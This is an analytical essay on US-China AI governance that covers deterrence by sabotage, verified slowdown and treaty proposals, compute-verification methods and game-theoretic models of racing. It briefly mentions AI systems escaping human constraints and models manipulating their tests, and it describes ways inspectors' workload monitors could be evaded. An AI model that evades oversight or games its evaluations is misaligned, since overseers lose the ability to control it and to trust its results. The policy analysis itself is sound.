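In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance") by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan adds that no country can manage such risks alone, which is also the starting point of the Western argument for cooperation.

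The proposed remedies are much milder than the warning. A companion piece on the journal's website, 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Working Together to Build a Fair and Reasonable System of Global AI Governance"), calls for red lines and for AI to stay under human control, but not for a slowdown. Because broad agreement is unlikely soon, it recommends building trust first through less sensitive projects, such as climate warnings, public-health monitoring and disaster relief. Joint disaster relief would do nothing directly to keep a superintelligence under control. The plan works only if trust gained on easy projects carries over to hard ones, and the piece gives no evidence that it would.

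Qing Yuan blames the lack of trust on "certain countries" that repeatedly impose export controls and form exclusive groups outside the United Nations. Qing Yuan argues that, as a result, the great powers have made little progress on controlling military AI or jointly assessing risks. Because Amodei would keep the export controls during negotiations, a Chinese reader may see his talk of safety as a way to hold China back, while an American may suspect that Beijing talks about safety to get the restricted chips.

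A commentary from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) applies this suspicion to every side. It argues that the American emphasis on existential risk from frontier models presents American companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it, and that China's slogan that AI safety is a "global public good" challenges Western dominance. These motives are a good reason to check each side's claims about AI, though a warning that serves somebody's interests can still be true.

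Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, gives a more practical reason to cooperate. As AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, a government may mistake a malfunction for an attack. Xiao therefore wants better channels for reporting major incidents, along with joint discussions of safety testing. These measures would help both countries even if they kept competing, and would require very little trust, but they would not give anyone more time to solve alignment.

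Sun Chenghao, also at the centre, would build on the November 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden that people must keep control over nuclear weapons. Sun suggests persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle, and later extending it to other strategic weapons. But Sun expects difficulties with verification and mutual distrust to hold back more ambitious military cooperation, and would put more effort into shared civilian risks, including loss of control over advanced AI.

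These scholars work under political limits and, in the Tsinghua volume, write partly for foreign readers, so the absence of open calls to race is weak evidence of what officials say in private. Not all of them accept the terms of the Western debate. Su and Jia (苏 and 贾, 2025) argue in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy") that comparing AI with nuclear technology hides differences in how the two work and what they do. Thinking in terms of a new Cold War also leaves out everyone except the two superpowers.

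Their criticism applies equally to advocates of racing and of cooperation, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the Cold War to show that rivals can cooperate. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Few could have trained a frontier model, and for now a deal between the United States and China would cover most of the developers that matter. But both papers predict that better algorithms and hardware will make huge data centres less necessary, and any other country that could then build advanced AI would also have to agree.

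## Deterrence, proposed agreements and how they could be checked

Many experts favor something between an open race and full cooperation. Some would rely on the threat of sabotage to deter anyone from rushing to build superintelligence. Others want narrow agreements between countries that keep competing, and a few have drafted plans to hold back AI development for a decade or more. All of these proposals depend on how much rivals can see of each other's work. A government can't deter a project it doesn't know about, and it won't keep to an agreement for long if it suspects the other side of cheating.

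### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that a government would fear a rival's attempt to build superintelligence because the rival might succeed and dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it. The government would therefore rather sabotage the project than wait. It could begin with cyberattacks that quietly spoil a training run and, in the extreme case, attack the data centres themselves, which are large and hard to defend. Since every major power knows this, they argued, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes the position of the great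 powers.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is loose. A country that can still retaliate after a nuclear attack can wait, and so can its enemy, but sabotage has to happen before the rival gets superintelligence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, analysts at the research organisation RAND, warned soon after the paper appeared that this could encourage preventive attacks. A government unsure how much time it had left would have a reason to strike early.

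It is also unclear what would count as a bid for dominance. A missile launch is easy to recognize, but AI improves gradually, and from the outside a training run that produces a slightly better chatbot looks much like one that produces something dangerous. In a reply to critics later in 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja suggested fully automated AI research as a red line and said that governments could make such lines clearer by discussing them. That line is harder to draw now than it was in 2025 because AI is helping to build its successors, and the US and China may not agree on how much automation is too much.

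The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that a government watching data centres and chip purchases could miss a discovery that lets its rival do far more with the same hardware. It could also mistake an ordinary expansion for a rush to build superintelligence and attack a project that threatened nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that big AI projects are hard to keep secret, because they employ many people and foreign spies already take an interest in them, and that deterrence has never required certainty.

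This is a fair answer for now, but it conflicts with what many supporters of an American lead want. Aschenbrenner and Christiano would both make American laboratories much harder to spy on. Beijing would then have less information about them when deciding whether to attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognise the general problem, and they want rivals to agree on how a conflict over AI would escalate, to build data centres away from cities and to allow some inspections. Stable deterrence would therefore need some cooperation, and without it the threat of sabotage may be more likely to start a war than to prevent one.

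In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps, Brundage and colleagues disagree about whether that danger would be greatest in the ambiguous period before AGI or during the rapid race itself. If the ambiguous period is more dangerous, clear red lines would be most useful now, when governments know least about where to draw them.

### Agreements that assume no trust

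Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, think that the United States and China aren't ready to slow down but still have plenty to talk about. Two months earlier, in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its AI safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. The two would meet to compare emerging threats and ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control.

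Sheehan thinks a long technical conversation reveals whether officials have thought hard about a risk, which helps predict what they might do about it, even though he does not expect either side to believe the other's promises. Without any information, each government will assume that the other is neglecting safety to win. Some of these exchanges might also help a rival build better AI. Sheehan would accept that if the gain in safety were large enough compared with the gain in capability, for example if a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, but the principle is sensible.

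This approach has the same weakness as shared safety tests, because officials can understand a risk and still take it. A dialogue would not expose a secret project either. Sheehan admits that his modest goals may not be enough, but they require very little. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) likewise argues that Washington has a security interest in safer AI even if it does not trust China, share frontier models with it or slow down.

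Supporters of talks disagree about whether to bargain. Sheehan would walk away if China only wanted to trade safety promises for looser chip controls, because he thinks nobody does safety work well as a grudging concession. Salib thinks bargaining is the only way to get a mutual slowdown, and that the United States must be ready to use the threat of throttling China. The two have different goals. A threat might persuade a government to accept a limit that inspectors can check, but it can't make engineers care about safety.

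Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, wants the two governments to agree in advance on what would trigger a slowdown in AI development. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, considers this more realistic than negotiating a permanent limit on the pace of development. The governments would draw up a list of warning signs, which could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research on its own, models becoming better at manipulating their tests, or an unusual jump in compute use. If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than the safeguards against it, developers would have to slow or pause specified kinds of work.

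This would appeal to governments that disagree about how near the danger is, since a government that thinks it remote would expect never to have to brake. But the first of those signs may already be visible, so a pact signed today could require braking almost at once. Someone would also have to decide whether a sign had appeared, and the leading country would have a strong incentive to deny it.

Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences bad enough, that compliance makes sense. The chance of detection this requires depends on how much a government could gain by cheating. If getting caught would lose it as much as getting away with it would gain, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection passes 50%. If the gain is ten times the loss, the chance has to be above 91%. Two governments that believe the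 winner takes everything therefore need much better inspections than two that don't.

Some experts propose alternatives to the model of two superpowers facing each other. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, argues that a hotline suits nuclear arsenals, which belong to a few states and stay in known places, but not AI models, which spread through ordinary commerce. Yang prefers an early-warning system to the channel the American government proposed around the September 2026 summit. Some contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues think traditional arms control suits AGI poorly. One alternative in the collection is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. That separation would be hard to maintain if the same general-purpose model can do both kinds of work.

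According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled because one side sent political officials and the other sent technical experts. Brookings wants each delegation to include both.

### A verified slowdown

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed plan for a verifiable slowdown in AI development. Larsen, Kokotajlo and four co-authors wrote it as a story in which the United States makes good decisions and other countries pursue their own interests. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, that delays superintelligence until 2040. The authors stress that they are recommending this course, not predicting it.

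*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) explains how the deal would work. Scott Alexander is a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text but does not speak for the project. The two countries would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, then find existing chips and move them to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors could monitor the other. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models there, under a capability limit that both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s the countries would pause for a while at AIs about as capable as the most gifted people, and put those AIs to work on alignment.

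The plan would also make AI research public. Kokotajlo told Axios in *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* that companies should reveal "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders could check their work. Publishing methods would help dozens of other companies catch up. The project wants this because it fears a world in which a handful of people control the only superintelligence. Other countries would have a limited say and receive a share of the benefits.

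The project proposes to enforce the deal through deterrence, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction." Each side would keep its newest computers where the other could destroy them, so a government that broke the agreement could expect to lose the hardware it needed to benefit from doing so. This threat is similar to the one in *Superintelligence Strategy* but better informed, because inspectors could tell a violation from an ordinary upgrade. One nuclear power might still hesitate to carry it out against another.

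Alexander gives several reasons for a slowdown of about a decade instead of a permanent stop. Agreements between rivals tend to collapse eventually. Some chips would stay hidden. As methods improve, dangerous AI will need less and less hardware, until nobody could check for it. The project estimates that a secret programme using the hidden chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The plan depends on this estimate, which is only a forecast about a process that no one has observed.

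One critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan is only half of a deal because it details how to make everyone's use of compute visible but includes no procedure for making decisions. This is a serious gap. If American scientists judged a new generation of models safe and Chinese scientists did not, the ceiling would either stay where it was, giving each side a veto, or rise over one side's objections, which would probably end the deal.

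Participants in a long exchange about *AI 2040* on the forum LessWrong raised a different problem. One argued that limits on data centres won't save anybody if researchers can still discover and publish far more efficient methods, and wanted to restrict the spread of such knowledge. A co-author of the plan replied that the scenario does slow research, and that censoring it further would leave the public less able to judge whether AI was safe. Another participant asked what would happen if only the two governments knew of a very efficient method. Each could then use it in secret, and neither could tell whether the other was. Neither side of the exchange offered a way to keep a dangerous discovery from spreading without making the deal harder to check.

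### A treaty to postpone superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose stopping AI's advance altogether, possibly for decades. The four researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. They think a shorter pause would be much better than none but doubt it would be enough.

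Their treaty measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. It bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (widely used Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site. The treaty also restricts research that would make AI generally more capable or undermine the inspections. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still make specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

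An Executive Council would govern the agreement, initially with only the United States and China as members, although the coalition would try to bring in every country. The four estimate that a deal between those two alone would fail within a couple of years because the next-closest developer would catch up. States would begin enforcement with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could escalate to other means of disrupting a project. The restrictions would end once alignment research had succeeded consistently over many years and governments had controls on misuse and a jointly monitored project ready to take over.

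The four acknowledge that the treaty would give up the American lead, forgo some of AI's benefits, expose some secrets to inspectors and give governments powers they could abuse. They also say that no government currently has the will to adopt it, so they suggest building up to it in stages. Someone who shares Erdil's longer timeline could reasonably refuse to accept these drawbacks yet.

### What a cap on training compute would catch

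If an H100 performs about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly half its theoretical maximum at a common level of precision, a cluster of 10,000 would reach the 10^24 limit in a little over two days. Training a model on a hundred times as much compute would occupy the same cluster for nearly eight months. Inspectors who knew where the chips were could easily catch a project of that size under the cap, but visits every few months would be too late to stop a run from crossing the limit, so someone would have to monitor large sites all the time.

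The treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 chips unmonitored. A 16-chip cluster would take about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only two weeks to reach 10^22, so the limit on unmonitored chips makes the ban much harder to evade than the lower threshold.

However, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times their limit. If the trend continued, the treaty would treat an equally capable model as follows.

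| Years after the treaty begins | Compute needed (FLOP) | Status under the treaty | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 × 10^24 | Banned | 16 years |
| 1 | 1.3 × 10^24 | Banned | 5 years |
| 2 | 4.4 × 10^23 | Needs approval | 21 months |
| 4 | 4.9 × 10^22 | Needs approval | 10 weeks |
| 6 | 5.5 × 10^21 | Unrestricted | 8 days |

Anyone can already download DeepSeek-R1, so little would be lost in that case. The same reasoning applies to more dangerous models. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, a hundred times the limit, would fall below the limit in just over four years. A fixed cap would therefore delay such models by a few years. To delay them longer, the parties would have to keep lowering the cap or slow the research that reduces the compute needed for training. The treaty restricts research for this reason, although its authors like that part least.

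The trend may not continue at that rate. Progress comes in jumps, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have saved about two years' worth of compute by itself. Automated research could speed up the decline. But many improvements work well only at large scale, so they would help a small cluster less. A cap on training also doesn't limit the capability gained by giving a finished model more computing time per answer, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge is a growing weakness of their approach.

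### Ways of checking

Inspectors would have to confirm that declared AI work was what its owner said it was, and that nobody was doing undeclared work somewhere else. Most of the new technology helps with the first task, while the second depends largely on knowing where the chips are.

Both demanding plans depend on counting chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that governments can detect, measure and withhold chips because they are physical, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Only a few companies design AI chips, and only a few factories make them. Inspectors at the factories could record each new chip and track it to its destination. For older chips, they would have to rely on sales records, tax and customs data, and searches. Manufacturers already keep such records and the United States already licenses exports, but rival governments have no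 shared register.

Any count of existing chips would miss some, and this matters much more under Scher and colleagues' treaty than under the AI Futures Project's plan. The AI Futures Project expects to find 98.5% of existing chips. In a country with the equivalent of a million H100s, the other 1.5% would be 15,000 chips, enough to cross the treaty's limit in a day and a half. The project can tolerate this because its plan lets monitored companies keep advancing, so a hidden programme with 1.5% of the chips would fall further behind. Scher and colleagues can't, because nobody else would be advancing under their treaty, and they say the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A complete halt therefore needs much more thorough searches than a slowdown does.

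Inspectors at a data centre could count the chips, see how they are connected and measure how much power they draw. This could be done today if governments let inspectors in, as some governments do at nuclear plants. Inspectors would learn little about sites they didn't know about, or about what the chips were computing between visits.

Declaring training runs addresses that last problem. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between capabilities research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every scheme for slowing AI, short of switching off the chips, needs these audited reports. For example, a rule that delays the use of a new model inside a company achieves little if nobody can see what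 the company's other computers are doing.

Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a procedure for verifying a slowdown in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. A company logs every job its chips run, along with the computing time, the model and the type of work. Auditors check the log, and the company publishes the totals. In their example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. They say the basic version isn't robust enough, because companies would be under great pressure to get around it, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reported 20% might be using 26%. That would be a substantial breach, but still far below 66%. The method covers only declared compute, and the hardest judgment is what counts as capabilities research.

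Sensors could check what a company declares about its AI workloads without anyone reading its code. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clipped a sensor around the cable that supplies an AI chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours while the chip was idle, training a model or answering queries. Kimpson taught a program to recognize permitted work, meaning everything except training. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. When the chip alternated between permitted work and hidden training, the program caught all 188 episodes of training, usually within about three seconds.

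These results are impressive for a method that learns without examples of cheating. But the method also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before acting on them. The method also needs an initial recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator trains a model during that recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of a fault.

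Monitoring on the chip would be more precise. A chip could report its location, or keep a tamper-resistant record of whether it was training a model or running one. Some current chips can already produce signed evidence about their own hardware and software, but Scher and colleagues regard such remote checks as immature and expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first. On-chip monitoring would also not cover chips made before it existed, unless someone retrofitted them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* outlines equipment that rival states could add to existing data centres without exposing their secrets, but it is a working draft, and engineers are invited to find its mistakes.

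Cryptography may eventually reduce how much inspectors need to see. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way for a provider to commit to a particular model and then prove that the model produced a given answer. An inspector could use such a proof to confirm that a company was running the model it had declared. The proof wouldn't cover other models on other machines, so inspectors would still need to count chips.

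Whistleblowers could expose secret sites or forbidden research that sensors would miss. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. People already report wrongdoing at AI companies, and some laws protect them. But whistleblowers may not come forward, and they are more likely to do so in a country where they risk losing their jobs than in one where they risk prison. Relying heavily on them to check an agreement would probably reveal more about American projects than Chinese ones.

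Intelligence agencies can already monitor another country's AI projects without its permission. Satellites can spot large data centres and their power supplies, and agencies can follow purchases, intercept messages and recruit insiders. These methods work best against big projects and badly against small ones, and satellites can't tell whether a data centre's chips are training models or serving customers. Governments are also reluctant to reveal how they know something, which makes it hard to prove a violation to anyone else.

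Together, these methods could make a large secret project very risky, because it would have to escape several kinds of detection at once. They would be much less reliable against a small project using an unusually efficient method. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, treats how certain inspectors need to be as a political choice. Governments that want only to understand each other's safety practices could start with what they have now, while a ban on superintelligence would require more confidence than any existing system can provide.

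The technology is still in development. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes a small group of engineers working on it. More than 100 researchers attended *AViD Workshop 2026*, a meeting on the subject in May. Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment for *AI 2040* would take one or two years to prepare. David, a blogger who claims no expertise, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to stop training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would allow the data centres to reopen.

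That gives governments a reason to fund verification research before they decide whether to slow down. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures jointly. Neither country would have to limit its AI to do this. If they wait until both want an agreement, the only one they can check may be far more drastic than the one they would have chosen.

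## Game theory on whether to race or hold back

How closely rivals need to inspect each other depends on what each would gain by cheating, and game theory offers a way to work that out. In the simplest version, two countries each choose between racing to AGI and holding back without knowing the other's choice, and each picks the option with the higher average score. Experts who use this method mostly agree on the calculations but disagree about the scores, and so about which game the countries are playing.

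### One race, several games

Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each country, winning a race is worth 10, losing one is worth −5, and a catastrophe is worth −100 to both. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and a country that races alone wins. Let *q* be the chance of catastrophe when one country races alone, and *p* the chance when both race.

If racing carries no danger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A country that races alone gets 10, and two that race get an average of 2.5 each. Racing is better whether the rival holds back (10 rather than 4) or races (2.5 rather than −5). So both countries race and get an average of 2.5, although each would get 4 if both held back.

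Now let *q* be 6% and *p* be 10%. A country that races alone has a 94% chance of 10 and a 6% chance of −100, which averages 3.4. That is less than 4, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too. If the rival races, racing yields −7.75 and holding back yields −10.7, so a country that expects a race should join it. This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who need each other to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone.

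If *q* is 10% and *p* is 20%, restraint is best whatever the rival does.

| Chance of catastrophe | Races alone | Both hold back | Both race | Holds back alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0, *p* = 0 | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | −5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *q* = 6%, *p* = 10% | 3.4 | 4 | −7.75 | −10.7 | Stag hunt |
| *q* = 10%, *p* = 20% | −1 | 4 | −18 | −14.5 | Restraint is always best |

The countries want the same things in all three rows, so which game they are in depends on their belief about the risk. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls global coordination the only solution to games of this kind, but in the last row each country would hold back even without an agreement.

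With these scores, mutual restraint becomes better than racing alone once *q* passes about 5.5%. Whether to join a rival's race depends on how much danger a second racer adds. If it adds none, a country may as well race, however high the danger, because holding back would not make it safer. With these scores, staying out becomes better once a second racer adds about seven percentage points to the danger.

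A fourth game, chicken, arises if one racer is fairly safe but two are very dangerous. With *q* at 3% and *p* at 15%, racing alone yields 6.7, which beats mutual restraint, but if both race, each gets about −12.9, which is worse than the −7.85 from staying out. Each country therefore has a reason to look committed to racing so that the other gives way, but if neither does, both get the worst result.

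The two countries may also disagree about the risk. A country that sees no danger will race whatever the other does. Its rival will race too, expecting −7.75, if it believes the figures in the second row, but will stay out if it believes those in the third, leaving the race to the country that worries less about safety. Inspections would not help in either case, because the unworried country wants to race even when it is sure that the other is holding back. Convincing it of the danger might help, so its rival has a selfish reason to share evidence of alarming behaviour in AI models. Karl Mueller similarly argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whatever the facts are.

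### RAND's model

In their RAND paper *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the choice as a game between two countries. Each country either stays on a baseline path or accelerates, putting less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI and receives *A*, while the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same path, each has a 50% chance of developing AGI, but a country that stays on the baseline while its rival accelerates has a lower chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both lose an amount, *c*, which covers dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

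Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If that is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in a stag hunt, a coordination game in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. Suppose that being first is worth 100 and being second 20, and that a country holding back alone has a 30% chance of being first. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.2 × 80, or 16, so restraint can last only if both countries judge the downside of acceleration, *c*, to be above 16.

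Even then, each country will accelerate if it expects the other to. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until the two countries have ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks. The researchers also want verification, so that each country can show the other it is holding back.

Part of this result depends on the assumption that the cost *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country facing an accelerating rival has therefore already incurred that cost and can only gain by accelerating too, so a game in which restraint is always best can't arise. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the strategies could change if two racers are more dangerous than one. They don't estimate *A*, *B*, *x* or *c*. Their mathematics produces a prisoner's dilemma for some values and a coordination game for others, so it doesn't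 fully support the report's title.

They then let the countries choose repeatedly. Game theorists have long known that two players in a prisoner's dilemma can cooperate if they expect to keep meeting and care enough about the future, because each can punish the other for cheating. But if they know which round is the last, both will cheat in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

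AGI complicates this because its arrival ends the game. In RAND's repeated version, AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round. If it doesn't arrive, the countries collect the returns from ordinary AI progress and choose again. Cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, when being first brings little extra benefit, when acceleration is dangerous, and when restraint brings large benefits in the meantime.

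One way to sustain mutual restraint is for both countries to hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. With the numbers above and *c* set at 6, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs in each round without AGI are assumed to be 3 each if both countries hold back, 2 each if both accelerate, and 4 for a country that accelerates alone and 1 for its rival. By RAND's formula, the threat of permanent acceleration then keeps both countries holding back as long as the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below about 40%. Above that, a country that accelerates first is too likely to win before its rival responds.

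On these assumptions, cooperation could last for years but would break down as AGI came close. Cooperation also depends on countries gaining more in the meantime from mutual restraint than from mutual acceleration. That may be true if racing wastes money, but two countries that accelerate would also get useful products sooner.

In a second RAND model, from *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China end up sabotaging each other in a single round, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Repeated rounds make the competition worse, as do powerful new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation can become possible once Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment. The two models differ on the effect of repetition, but in both, fear of a shared catastrophe makes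 cooperation more attractive.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. That case assumes that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and examine what would follow.

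A rival would then have good reason to attack the project before it was finished, as *Superintelligence Strategy* also argued. The racing country would be safe from attack only if its rival had not noticed the danger, if the project stayed secret, or if the rival expected to win. But a rival that hasn't noticed the danger isn't racing, and a project that needs enormous data centres is hard to hide. A rival that expects to win must be so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety. Better security would give the rival more reason to use force, because it couldn't keep up by stealing the technology.

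The assumptions also make two familiar dangers worse. A superintelligence could defeat every army only if it improved too suddenly for other countries to keep pace, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. If its makers did control it, they could overpower their own country as well as foreign ones.

This is a good reply to anyone who holds both assumptions. It is much weaker against someone who wants the United States to stay ahead in AI for ordinary economic and military reasons. Katzke and Futerman say a country can stay ahead in this way without racing to superintelligence.

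Katzke and Futerman conclude that the countries face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, a country wants to cheat even when it knows that its rival is complying, so an agreement has to include penalties. In a stag hunt, a country has no reason to cheat on a rival that complies, so inspections only have to make each side confident enough that the other is complying. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that verification could be sufficient even if it were far from perfect.

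How much a country needs to trust its rival before holding back depends on the scores. The paper's example gives each country 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. (Its printed table has to be read with the column player's score first, since otherwise restraint would be best whatever the rival did.) With those scores, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will. The threshold is 50% for a standard stag hunt in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, and 83% for the one in the second row of the table above.

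Katzke and Futerman argue that the more harmful a mutual race would be compared with mutual restraint, the less trust a country needs. This is true only if the other scores stay the same. In the 83% example, a race is a disaster for both countries, but a country gains only 0.6 by complying if its rival complies and loses 2.95 by complying if its rival cheats. The danger of a race also lowers the score for being left behind, because the rival's AI could kill the people of a country that held back.

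In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, holding back requires even more trust. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't, which it considers as bad as losing control. They accept that a government concerned only with its survival would go ahead. It would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too.

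Katzke and Futerman also say that a "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval is enough to make both countries prefer mutual restraint. With the scores used earlier, a 3% chance of catastrophe would not be enough. Their conclusion therefore depends on the size of the risk, and they take no position on how likely loss of control is.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", in which countries race even though they expect to lose by it, because coming second looks worse. Two countries that both raced in the stag hunt above would be in this position, since each would accept −7.75 to avoid −10.7. The paper argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. This objection is strong in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt a pause can work without changing the payoffs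 if it changes what each side expects the other to do.

### When one country is ahead

The games described so far treat the two countries as equals. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow one country to be ahead. They assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if a country that raced reaches superintelligence first, and work out how bad a catastrophe would have to be, relative to the value of winning safely, for pausing to make sense.

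Suppose the countries are level, the winner takes everything and the better-placed country usually wins. Under the paper's formulas, both countries race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and both pause if it is more than about 8.9 times as bad. Between those values, they are in a stag hunt.

The outcome changes when one country has a clear lead. If that country would win 88% of the time when both go at the same speed, and a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a win is good, the leader pauses and the follower races in the hope of overtaking it. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion. Using a lead to pause for safety is risky in this case because the pause gives the follower a better chance of winning.

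The model may make pausing look better than it would be in reality. A country that pauses in the model can still reach superintelligence first, and if it does, the outcome is always safe, so "pausing" here means slow and perfectly careful development. A real moratorium would not give countries that chance. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

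Roussel and colleagues also argue that a joint pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. These are signs of concern, but they don't measure how much of a lead any government would give up because of it.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

Companies face a similar choice. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), three researchers then at OpenAI, examined in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* when it would be rational for a company to keep investing in safety if its rivals might not. Companies that cooperate in this sense maintain an acceptable level of investment in safety, security and social benefit, but still compete on everything else.

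Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more attractive. *High Trust* is a company's confidence that its rival will cooperate. *Shared Upside* is a large benefit when both cooperate. *Low Exposure* means that a company loses little if it cooperates and its rival doesn't, and *Low Advantage* means that the rival gains little in that case. *Shared Downside* is a large loss when neither cooperates.

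Small changes in the last four can greatly reduce how much trust cooperation requires. The table applies them one at a time to the earlier stag hunt.

| Change to the stag hunt | Factor | Trust required |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 83% |
| Mutual restraint is worth 6 instead of 4 | Shared Upside | 53% |
| Losing is worth 0 instead of −5 | Low Exposure | 45% |
| Winning is worth 9 instead of 10 | Low Advantage | 62% |
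| The chance of catastrophe if both race is 12% instead of 10% | Shared Downside | 60% |

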